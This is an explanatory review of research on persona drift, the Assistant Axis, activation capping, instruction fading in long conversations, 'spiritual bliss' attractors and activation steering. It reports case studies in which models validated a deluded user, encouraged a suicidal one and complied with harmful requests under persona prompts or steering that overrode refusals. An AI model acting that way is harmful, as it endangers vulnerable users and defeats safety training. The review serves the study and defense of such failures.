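Stronger steering often produced theatrical, mystical prose. Asked who it was while playing a judge, Gemma answered, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Llama, playing a planner, described "pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos" before naming itself Ka'zion. Llama and Gemma shifted to this style under the strongest steering. Qwen sometimes did too, but it also continued to invent human lives.

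The models were not prompted to write mystically, so they were not copying the style from the context. Mysticism is also unlikely to be the most common style in pretraining text, and developers do not usually train assistants to write this way. Lu and colleagues suggest that the style corresponds to the average persona at the opposite end of the axis from the assistant, which fits how they built the axis. In Qwen, traits such as "grounded" and "transparent" lie toward the assistant's end, and "dramatic" and "enigmatic" lie toward the other. A strong push away from the assistant should therefore make the text more dramatic and enigmatic.

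The exact steering direction also matters. When the researchers steered Qwen along the direction in which its role vectors varied most, instead of the very similar Assistant Axis, it invented human lives more often and used the mystical style less. If Qwen had only one fallback when steered away from the assistant, such a small change in direction should have had less effect.

### Conversations that move models away

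Models also moved away from the default assistant without steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, personal problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject for each pair of tested model and simulated user. The tested models had no system prompt, so any character other than the default assistant came from the conversation.

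All three models stayed near the default assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted in some of the latter, probably because users had asked for a particular creative voice. All three moved clearly away from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift from the assistant in some of 23 models during much longer coding sessions.

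The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept models close to the assistant. Personal disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away. The drift therefore looks more like a response to the latest message than a gradual loss of character, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

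So the axis may partly measure subject and tone. A good answer to a grieving person should sound different from one about a software bug, and a lower score need not mean that the model has taken on another identity. Lu and colleagues tested whether the score also predicts harmful behaviour. They gave Qwen, Llama or Gemma a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models very rarely complied when the first answer was close to the assistant.

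When a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user who was expressing suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues chose these conversations as case studies, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

In a contrasting case study, Qwen started out in the role of a criminal information broker, as the user had requested, and gave unethical advice. The user then asked a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen moved back toward the assistant. When the user next asked for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". Familiar requests caused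 this return to the default, whereas the claim about reversion predicts that unusual ones would.

### Activation capping

To keep models close to the assistant, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they fall too far from the assistant's end of the axis. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with:

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves an activation at 2 up by 3 and leaves an activation at 7 alone. The rest of the activation does not change. Ordinary steering adds the same amount every time, even when the activation is already above τ.

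The researchers set τ from the range of positions in the role-play data and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tested the cap with prompts that assign a persona, such as an extremist or a hacker, to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

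Many harmful answers would still remain. Across all three models, these prompts had produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. A 60% reduction would leave between 26% and 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the cap using results from these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new prompts.

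In replays of the harmful conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The user's messages were the same, so the cap must have changed the models' replies. The replays are better evidence than the correlations for the claim that a model's position on the axis helps cause its behaviour.

Capping might be a poor choice for a developer who wants a strong persona, since it works by keeping the model near the default assistant. With the cap, Qwen still played an information broker but steered the user toward legal alternatives. The four tests did not measure whether capping also weakens harmless characters, such as a villain in a story or a sarcastic museum guide.

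### What lies beyond the assistant

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models toward the assistant but "only loosely tethers them to it". The strange philosophical conversations moved models away from the assistant, and strong steering turned an economist or a planner into a mystic. Models can therefore fall back on the default assistant in some unusual conditions and move away from it in others.

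The claim might still hold for some cases if the majority differs between them. Qwen's invented birthplaces might be a return to pretraining text, most of which humans wrote. The drift in conversations fits the majority in the context better, because the user's latest message predicted so much of it. Neither majority explains the mystical style well. Spiritual characters seem to have been on the opposite side from helpful professionals even in the base models, which could explain the style even if such characters were not common.

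The drift in emotional conversations might be another kind of post-training default. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's replies to the deluded user as sycophantic, meaning they reinforced what the user already believed. If post-training rewarded agreement with users, Qwen could have moved away from the assistant's usual tone while showing another behaviour learned in the same training. The study can't test this because it doesn't separate the effects of different post-training data.

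*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises another view, the writer Nostalgebraist's argument that the assistant is a fictional character who was never clearly defined, and that models fill in the gaps with patterns from both stages of training. On this view, a measured adviser and a devoted companion could both be versions of the assistant, and which one appears would depend on the conversation. This fits the differences between subjects, but it would also fit many other results, so nobody can test it without a more specific prediction.

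Researchers could test this more directly by giving a base model the same conversations and checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the drifted replies than to a capped model's replies. If it did, this would support the view that drift is a return to pretraining behaviour. They could also change the user's tone while keeping the subject the same, to see how much of the drift depends on tone. Lu and colleagues' models are suitable for this because their developers have released base versions of some of them. However, none is a frontier model, and the study ran them without reasoning, so the results might differ in current assistants.

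The two studies may be more compatible than they look. Paul's persona survived a personal conversation but was lost after a single routine heartbeat, and ordinary requests brought Qwen back from the role of information broker to the default assistant. In both cases, impersonal tasks may have favoured the default assistant, while a conversation rich in character favoured something else. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) similarly found that assigned characters became more like the model without a persona as dialogues went on, particularly in conversations with a practical goal. To test this on Paul, an experimenter could remove the persona after either a coding question or a personal exchange of the same length, both written by a person, and then ask the agent who it is.

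## Long conversations

As a conversation grows, the original instructions make up less of the text a model receives, and earlier messages make up more. If longer conversations make a model return to its training defaults, its late replies should resemble those of the same model without instructions. If they make it continue the pattern of the conversation, its late replies should resemble the earlier messages. These predictions are often the same, because many conversations consist largely of default behaviour. Repetition alone did not make the agent Paul lose his persona, so any effect of length probably depends on what the conversation contains.

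### Fading instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 70B, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One might be told to reply in French, for example, and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt.

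Over 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. It saw only the partner's messages, not the partner's system prompt, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the conversation. To rule out the partner's instruction as the cause of the fading, Li and colleagues also ran the test with a partner that had no system prompt. But a partner without a system prompt writes like the default assistant, so in that version the default and the conversation both favour the same behaviour.

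The researchers suggested that attention decay causes the fading. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of s tokens is:

π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

If an attention head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of it when the conversation reached 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000. The share would fall slightly with each new token. In one head examined in Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share instead stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. The proposed explanation is a simplified model in which the assistant's own text stays within a narrow range of internal representations, while text from someone else widens that range.

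Li and colleagues acknowledge that this only shows attention and obedience falling together. They then raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scaled down the attention to everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The model followed its system prompt better, about as well as when they kept repeating the prompt during the conversation. But extra attention could strengthen a fading instruction even if something else had made it fade. Attention decay also explains only why an instruction loses force, not what the model does instead.

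### Compliance turn by turn

Newer models still follow instructions less well in long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The researchers took rules from real users' requests, such as to make all responses snarky, and kept only those that models mostly broke when nobody had stated them. These are therefore against-prior rules, although the researchers measured the defaults on four small models, only two of which were among the 11.

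Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last with a single rule, and by 38% with three rules from the start. It fell by 63% when the user gave one rule first and added two more later, but this figure partly reflects the larger number of rules at the end. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule.

When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. This is evidence against the idea that models generally get worse at following instructions as a conversation gets longer, and against the idea that they simply copy their earlier replies. Most of those replies had probably broken the new rule, so a model that copied them should have done worst right after the change. After this recovery, accuracy fell again, often faster than at the start of the conversation. A recent instruction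 seems to outweigh both the default behaviour and the earlier replies, but only for a while.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in shorter conversations. It tested 14 models on the final reply of conversations with four to ten user turns. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as recent ones, and conversation length made no detectable difference. Models did worse on tasks with more rules, meeting every requirement in 33.4% of tasks with one rule and 12.5% of tasks with three, although their success on each individual rule hardly changed.

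The two results may both be right, since 50 turns is much longer than ten. The conversations also differed in who wrote the earlier replies. In *SEQUOR*, each model continued from its own replies, including those that broke the rules, whereas in *ComplexIF* all the models continued from replies written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. If those replies mostly followed the rules, they would have served as examples, and context anchoring would have helped the tested models comply.

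Forgetting is another possible cause of the decline. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed requirements, such as a budget, and asked for a proposal. In some runs, the user asked for improvements over six turns, such as making the proposal more novel. In others, the user just wrote "Continue." Between turns, Kruthof asked the models to restate the requirements in a separate copy of the conversation, so their answers would not affect later replies.

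The models restated the requirements almost perfectly but often did not keep to them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the requirements correctly but did not fully meet them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4, a stricter judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of these failures stretched a requirement rather than clearly breaking it. Because the brief was still in the model's context, a correct restatement shows only that the model could find the requirements, not that it had kept them in mind while writing.

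The neutral runs help separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. On a scale from 0 to 4, proposals scored 3.77 for keeping to the brief when the model wrote them in one turn and 3.66 after repeated requests to continue. Requests for improvements lowered the score by about another 0.3 points. Most of the decline therefore came from what the user asked for, and a model that adds a component because the user just asked for one is following the latest message rather than reverting to a default.

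Earlier replies can also make a model favour one instruction over another. In *IHDec* (2026), a model with a built-in signal marking its system instructions followed them least often when the user contradicted them twice over several turns. The paper links this mainly to the conversation history, which reinforced the format the user had asked for.

### Personas over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* tests reversion most directly, because it ran the same dialogues with and without a persona and so also measured each model's default behaviour. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott and HAL 9000, in dialogues of over 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, in others.

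The researchers gave the models a personality questionnaire at several points in the dialogues. The answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward those the model gave without a persona. The researchers also used software to find word patterns that distinguished the character's replies from the default assistant's, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the assistant. Over the dialogues, the character's patterns became rarer and the assistant's more common. By the end, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the beginning.

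Copying could explain part of this, because once a model answers a recipe request in a neutral voice, that answer becomes an example for the next one. But the interviews were full of talk about the character, so copying should have kept the persona strong there. It still faded, though less than in the practical dialogues, which is good evidence of a pull toward the default in addition to any effect of copying. Larger models drifted less. Few users will see the full effect, since these dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real conversations.

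Fine-tuning can prevent some of this drift. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic deliberation with models playing particular participants. In one set of simulations, the accuracy of recognising the right speaker fell late on by 38 to 45 percentage points for GPT models that had only a prompt, but changed by 13 points or less for fine-tuned versions. The paper suggests that the transcript grew more similar to the fine-tuned models' training examples as it got longer. If so, a long conversation is off distribution only for a model that wasn't trained on similar ones.

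### When and how to remind a model

Developers who can't fine-tune a model can repeat its instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

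Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others came only when the score had moved too far from its starting point. Each contained the full persona description, two sentences telling the model to stay in character, or a new instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once reminders could take effect.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
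|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. It also did not reduce the number of reminders, because most conversations drifted often enough to trigger at least as many as the schedule provided. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. The specific instructions worked much better than the others, but the model that wrote them had access to the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so the instructions may have improved those symptoms more than the persona as a whole.

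Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply, and its effect was brief. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder. It fell by about half a point in intervals with the short reminder and rose slightly in those with the full persona. Some of this difference comes from the steep decline before the first reminder, but the pattern resembles the short-lived recovery after a new rule in *SEQUOR*.

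Leins and colleagues did not measure how the models would talk in this setting without a persona, so it is unclear why a student shows fewer symptoms. The student may be turning into the default assistant, or may have picked up the calmer tone of the friend, which was also played by a model. They left out a default persona because earlier work had found little drift in it. Little drift would be expected if other personas drift towards the default, but it could also occur because a score that starts near zero has little room to fall.

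### When the user changes language

In the studies so far, the model's default and the conversation usually favoured similar responses. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) made them conflict by changing the language of the user's last message. The researchers took 182 conversations of three to 19 turns from an existing test of whether models remember information and instructions from earlier turns, and translated them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic.

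In one condition, the conversation was in English and the final question was in one of the other languages. The other condition reversed the languages. The table shows how often five models, running without extended reasoning, replied in the language of the final question. For three of them, the researchers also added the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message."

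| Model | Switch from English | Switch to English | Switch to English, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

This is the reverse of falling back on English. When the user switched to English for the final question, Claude and Command R+ almost never replied in English, even though both the question and the supposed default favoured it. Claude had understood the question, since its accuracy on the tasks was about the same as when the whole conversation was in the other language. Longer conversations did not make English replies more common either. Gemini's share of replies in English fell from 82.4% in the shortest conversations to 60.9% in the longest.

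Kim and colleagues call Claude's behaviour "context anchoring", but the term fits only when the conversation switches to English, not when it switches from English. A model that continued in the language of the conversation would have answered a Spanish question in English after an English conversation, and Claude rarely, if ever, did this.

Their results for other pairs of languages suggest a different explanation. When a Chinese conversation ended with a German question, Claude replied in German 64.3% of the time. When a German conversation ended with a Chinese question, it replied in Chinese 35.2% of the time, which leaves up to 64.8% for German. For Spanish and Arabic, the figures were 81.3% Arabic when Arabic came last and up to 80.8% when it came first. So which language came last seems to have made almost no difference. Claude appears to have favoured German over Chinese, Arabic over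 Spanish, and all four over English. (The study counted only replies that matched the final question, so some of the others may have been in a third language or a mixture.)

A preference like this could still be a trained default that applies to conversations rather than to a single language. For example, a model may have learned to reply in a language other than English whenever the user has written in it. Developers had a reason to teach this, because earlier models such as Llama 3 often answered such users in English. Such a default would also fit the Korean replies to mostly English questions described near the start. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that some developers trained for consistency and others for the user's immediate request, but neither explanation has direct support.

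The explicit instruction failed even though naming the language worked well in single messages. Unlike those instructions, it required the model to work out which language applied, and it came before the whole conversation. Repeating the test with "Reply in English" in the final message would show whether these models can't easily override their trained behaviour or just gave little weight to a general rule.

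### Debates between models

When two copies of one model talk to each other, every message reflects the same training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* used such conversations to look for the behaviour that each model settles into. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. The researchers used software to convert each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

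Debates between copies started from the same opening statement but ended in a different region for each model. The researchers call these regions attractors, by analogy with the states into which a physical system settles. They measured the separation with a score:

score(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their centre, and D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of B, the nearest other model. The paper treats a score, D(A, B) / W(A), above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But D(A, B) equals W(A) + W(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres, so the score can't be below 1, and two models with identical sets of final replies would each score 2. The reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and half are below 2. A model can score below 2 and still have a separate region if its nearest neighbour's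 replies vary less than its own, but the scores alone don't establish separation.

The repeated runs are better evidence. The researchers ran selected debates three times, and the repeats ended in similar regions. The models still moved apart when they had neutral roles instead of sides to argue. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most.

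In debates between different models, the partner affected where each model ended up. On a scale from a model's own usual end point (0) to its partner's (1), GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku to 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. Models also moved off the line between the two end points, by about 0.8 of its length, so the results were not simply a blend of the two models' habits.

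Both training and context therefore shaped where these conversations ended, and their relative influence varied by model. The study did not compare the end points with each model's ordinary single replies, so it can't show whether the models returned to an existing default or developed a style that appears only in long exchanges.

### "Spiritual bliss"

Anthropic described the best-known attractor in its 2025 system card (a report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model could talk about anything, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. They then thanked each other at length, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. In 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one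 conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors". It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases.

This is unlikely to be the majority behaviour in any training set. Spiritual writing is surely a small part of pretraining text, and few post-training conversations can have consisted of emoji and silence. Late in a conversation, such messages do make up most of the context, which helps explain why they continue, but not why they start.

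A small tendency learned in training could grow over a long conversation between two copies of a model. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss the writer Scott Alexander's theory that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's warmth. Bowman finds this about right and suspects that models learn the warmth in fine-tuning. If each message were 5% warmer than the last, the fiftieth would be nearly 11 times as warm as the first. On this account, the state the conversation ends in need not have been common in training, or even present.

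The theory leaves some things unexplained. Bowman and Fish agree that they don't know the cause, and Fish is surprised that this one tendency dominates so consistently. One of the interviewers objected that a feedback loop should make the conversations more and more excited, but they eventually become calm and almost empty.

Part of the answer may be that the copies had nothing left to discuss but had to keep replying. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the mystical stage. The later emoji and silence may therefore be partly a breakdown into repetition, like the loops that smaller models fall into when they run out of facts. Such a breakdown would not explain why the content is spiritual. Other models also became mystical when researchers steered them away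 from the Assistant Axis, but those models had not been talking to copies of themselves.

Researchers could test the feedback theory by pairing Claude Opus 4 with a partner that doesn't return its warmth, such as Grok 4.1. If the theory is right, the spiritual stage should come later or not at all. They could also give a base model the first half of one of these conversations. If the model continued toward blessings and silence, the pattern would come at least partly from pretraining, which would make it likely after such an exchange even though it is rare in pretraining text overall.

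## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and predicting the next token, without changing the prompt. This leaves less room for the copying that makes long conversations hard to interpret. Strong steering also takes a model far from its training conditions, so if unusual conditions make models return to their defaults, strong steering should too.

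### How steering works

The most common method gets a direction from examples. To make a model more joyful, for instance, a developer would do the following.

1. Collect a set of joyful texts and a contrasting set. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had models generate 500 texts for each set. The contrasting texts either expressed the opposite quality or came from an empty prompt.
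2. Run both sets through the model and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add the result, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer whenever the model runs.

In symbols:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h ← h + αv

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the joyful and contrasting texts, v is the steering vector, h is the model's activation for a token, and α is the strength. If one number in the activation averages 3 in the joyful texts and 1 in the contrasting texts, the difference is 2, so a strength of 1.5 adds 3 to that number. A negative strength pushes the model away from joy. The Assistant Axis and the language vectors described earlier are also differences between averages.

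The subtraction should cancel whatever the two sets have in common, such as ordinary grammar, but any other difference between them stays in the vector. If the joyful texts are also more informal, steering toward joy will make the model more informal too.

### States that no prompt can produce

Steering takes a model off distribution in a stricter sense than an unusual prompt, which is off distribution only to some degree. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering.

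A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model can read only a limited number of tokens. The possible prompts therefore produce a finite number of points in a continuous space of activations. Moving one of these points in a random direction would almost certainly give a point that no prompt can produce.

A real steering vector comes from the model it steers and so is not random, which means the proof has to rule out that steered states systematically match ordinary ones. Mishra and colleagues treat the distance between the steered state for one prompt and the ordinary state for another as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which leaves only the second possibility.

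The theorem assumes that the network uses real-analytic functions such as GELU, that its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient steps. Each contrasting set must contain at least two prompts. "Almost surely" refers to the random choice of starting weights. Another theorem shows that if a vector is designed to match some other prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely separate again at the next token.

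The result covers only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The result would apply equally to steering too weak to change a single word, so it doesn't measure how far a steered state is from ordinary ones. The proof also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them, but experiments on a model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

In those experiments, the researchers tried to recover prompts from activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. With three small models, they recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The closest match was usually the token already in the prompt, even under strong steering. Steering had not put the models into the state that another, more common prompt of the same length would produce.

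A prompt can still lead to similar behaviour through different internal states. Steering can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, for example, and Llama 3.2 1B also often complied when its prompt contained 32 or 64 examples of compliance. However, those examples moved its activations further from the steered ones. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether prompting can produce the same behaviour as steering, which has to be tested for each model. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist internal interference never complied when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Here", but steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

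### What happens as the strength grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed steering in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering changes the probability of each token z as follows:

steered probability ∝ original probability × e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log probability of the token in the positive examples minus its average in the contrasting ones. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. As in the odds formula, each unit of strength multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a constant factor.

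The table shows an invented example with three possible next words.

| Strength | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises, then falls as the more distinctive "ecstatic" overtakes it. The theory predicts this rise and fall for most tokens, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues found it in real models too. This pattern implies a useful range of strengths, in which words related to joy have become likely but the model has not yet narrowed its output to a few of them.

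Steering in either direction also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. According to the theory, this harm grows with the square of the steering strength while the strength is small, so doubling the strength quadruples the harm but only doubles the shift in log odds. Weak steering can therefore change behaviour noticeably with little harm to prediction, but the harm soon becomes significant as the strength increases.

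In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit and the harm of steering separately in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt, they took two answers that differed in the quality they were steering, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They defined preference as the log odds of the first answer over the second, and utility as the log odds of giving either answer instead of anything else. If the two answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, the preference odds are 3 to 1 and the utility odds are 4 to 96. If both probabilities fell to a tenth, preference would stay the same but utility would drop.

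Preference rose almost linearly with steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, eventually levelling off too. When utility is very low, the output may be incoherent or may not answer the prompt.

The proposed explanation is that activations for familiar inputs lie near a manifold, a thin and usually curved region within the much larger space of possible activations. Steering moves them off this region, and the later layers become less able to process them. Xu and colleagues represent this loss with a factor that shrinks with distance:

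D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation lies on the manifold, and L and p determine how quickly the factor falls on either side. Curves based on this formula usually explained over 95% of the variation in the data. However, they have several adjustable constants for each steering direction, so they could fit many smooth rises and falls. The fit also doesn't involve measuring the distance to a manifold, so it is only indirect evidence that leaving the manifold causes the breakdown.

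### Is the end state a default?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out what extreme steering does to a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size. Once αv is much larger than h, the rescaled input contains almost nothing from the prompt, and the probabilities for the next token settle at fixed values that depend on the direction of the vector.

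This resembles the image classifiers that gave a constant output for unfamiliar pictures, except that the steering vector determines the output here. The classifiers' output was determined by constants learned in training and was usually close to the optimal constant solution. At a strength of 200, steering toward joy made tokens such as "happiness" and "laughter" highly probable, steering toward evil favoured "destruction" and "terror", and steering toward mathematics favoured "algebra". If extreme conditions returned a model to a single training default, these vectors should all have led to the same output. The mystical style of models steered strongly away from the Assistant Axis is also consistent with the output depending on the vector.

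Under extreme steering, the most probable words were related to the vector, so the output wasn't pure noise. But for some layers and concepts, the most probable token was a punctuation mark such as a full stop or a dash. Punctuation is common in almost all text, so these cases could be a partial return to the overall token frequencies of training. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities under extreme steering with those frequencies.

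When Bigelow and colleagues steered models very strongly toward personas in yes-or-no tests, the probability of the persona's answer approached 50%, even with many examples of the persona in the prompt. This breakdown differs from a return to the default assistant, which should have brought the probability well below 50%, because they had chosen personas that the models were unlikely to match by default.

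A result of 50% could come from random guessing or from a constant answer. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model that always said "yes" would match the persona exactly half the time. A constant answer would fit the proof that extreme steering makes the output independent of the prompt. Telling the two apart would require the individual answers, because the average could be the same in both cases.

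### Straight lines and curved paths

If steering fails because it moves activations off the manifold, steering along the manifold should work better. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the model's activations over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. The seven points lay in order around a loop.

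To change the model's answer from Tuesday to Friday, ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line through the inside of the loop formed by the activations for the seven days. Another method follows a smooth curve fitted through those seven points. On the curved path, the most probable answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-consecutive days. In some tasks, near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens together became more probable than any single answer of the correct type.

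The researchers then measured how far the model's probabilities were from those it produces without steering, and added up this distance along each path. For days of the week, the total was 0.93 for straight paths and 0.34 for curved ones. Averaged over days, months, letters and ages, the total was about 2.8 times as large for straight paths as for curved ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would move the output naturally from one day to another, and the path they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line. This is better evidence for the manifold explanation than a fit to the effects of steering strength, because they had fitted the curve to unsteered activations before testing it.

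Most points on the curve lie between averages over many prompts, so almost certainly no single prompt produces them exactly either. But steering through them gave nearly normal output, so being off distribution in this strict sense doesn't cause a model to break down. The activation's distance from the region of ordinary activations seems to matter more.

The experiments used short answers with a known order, so it is unclear whether sycophancy or a persona has a similar curve. They also don't show whether off-manifold steering leads to a default answer. To test this, researchers would need to identify which day the model favours without a question and check whether the misplaced probability goes to that day.

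### Models that recover from steering

Sometimes a steered model goes off topic, detects the problem in its reply and starts again. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning resistance from within the model. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered each reply toward an unrelated subject. In most tests, they steered with the directions of sparse autoencoder features, such as one for cooking terms.

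In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it toward the topic of human body positions. It first discussed standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge, another language model, gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering was still affecting the output.

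The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies and scored higher on its last attempt than on its first in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models improved this way in less than 1% of their steered replies. Size may explain the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and training. None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering.

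The next table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B under different conditions.

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with autoencoder features | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Same, with 26 features related to self-correction removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, with a prompt to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering with directions from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% |

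Removing 26 randomly chosen features that were similarly active did not reduce the recoveries. The 26 original features therefore seem to contribute to recovery, though most recoveries still occurred when they were removed. The Wikipedia result shows that the effect does not depend on using autoencoder features.

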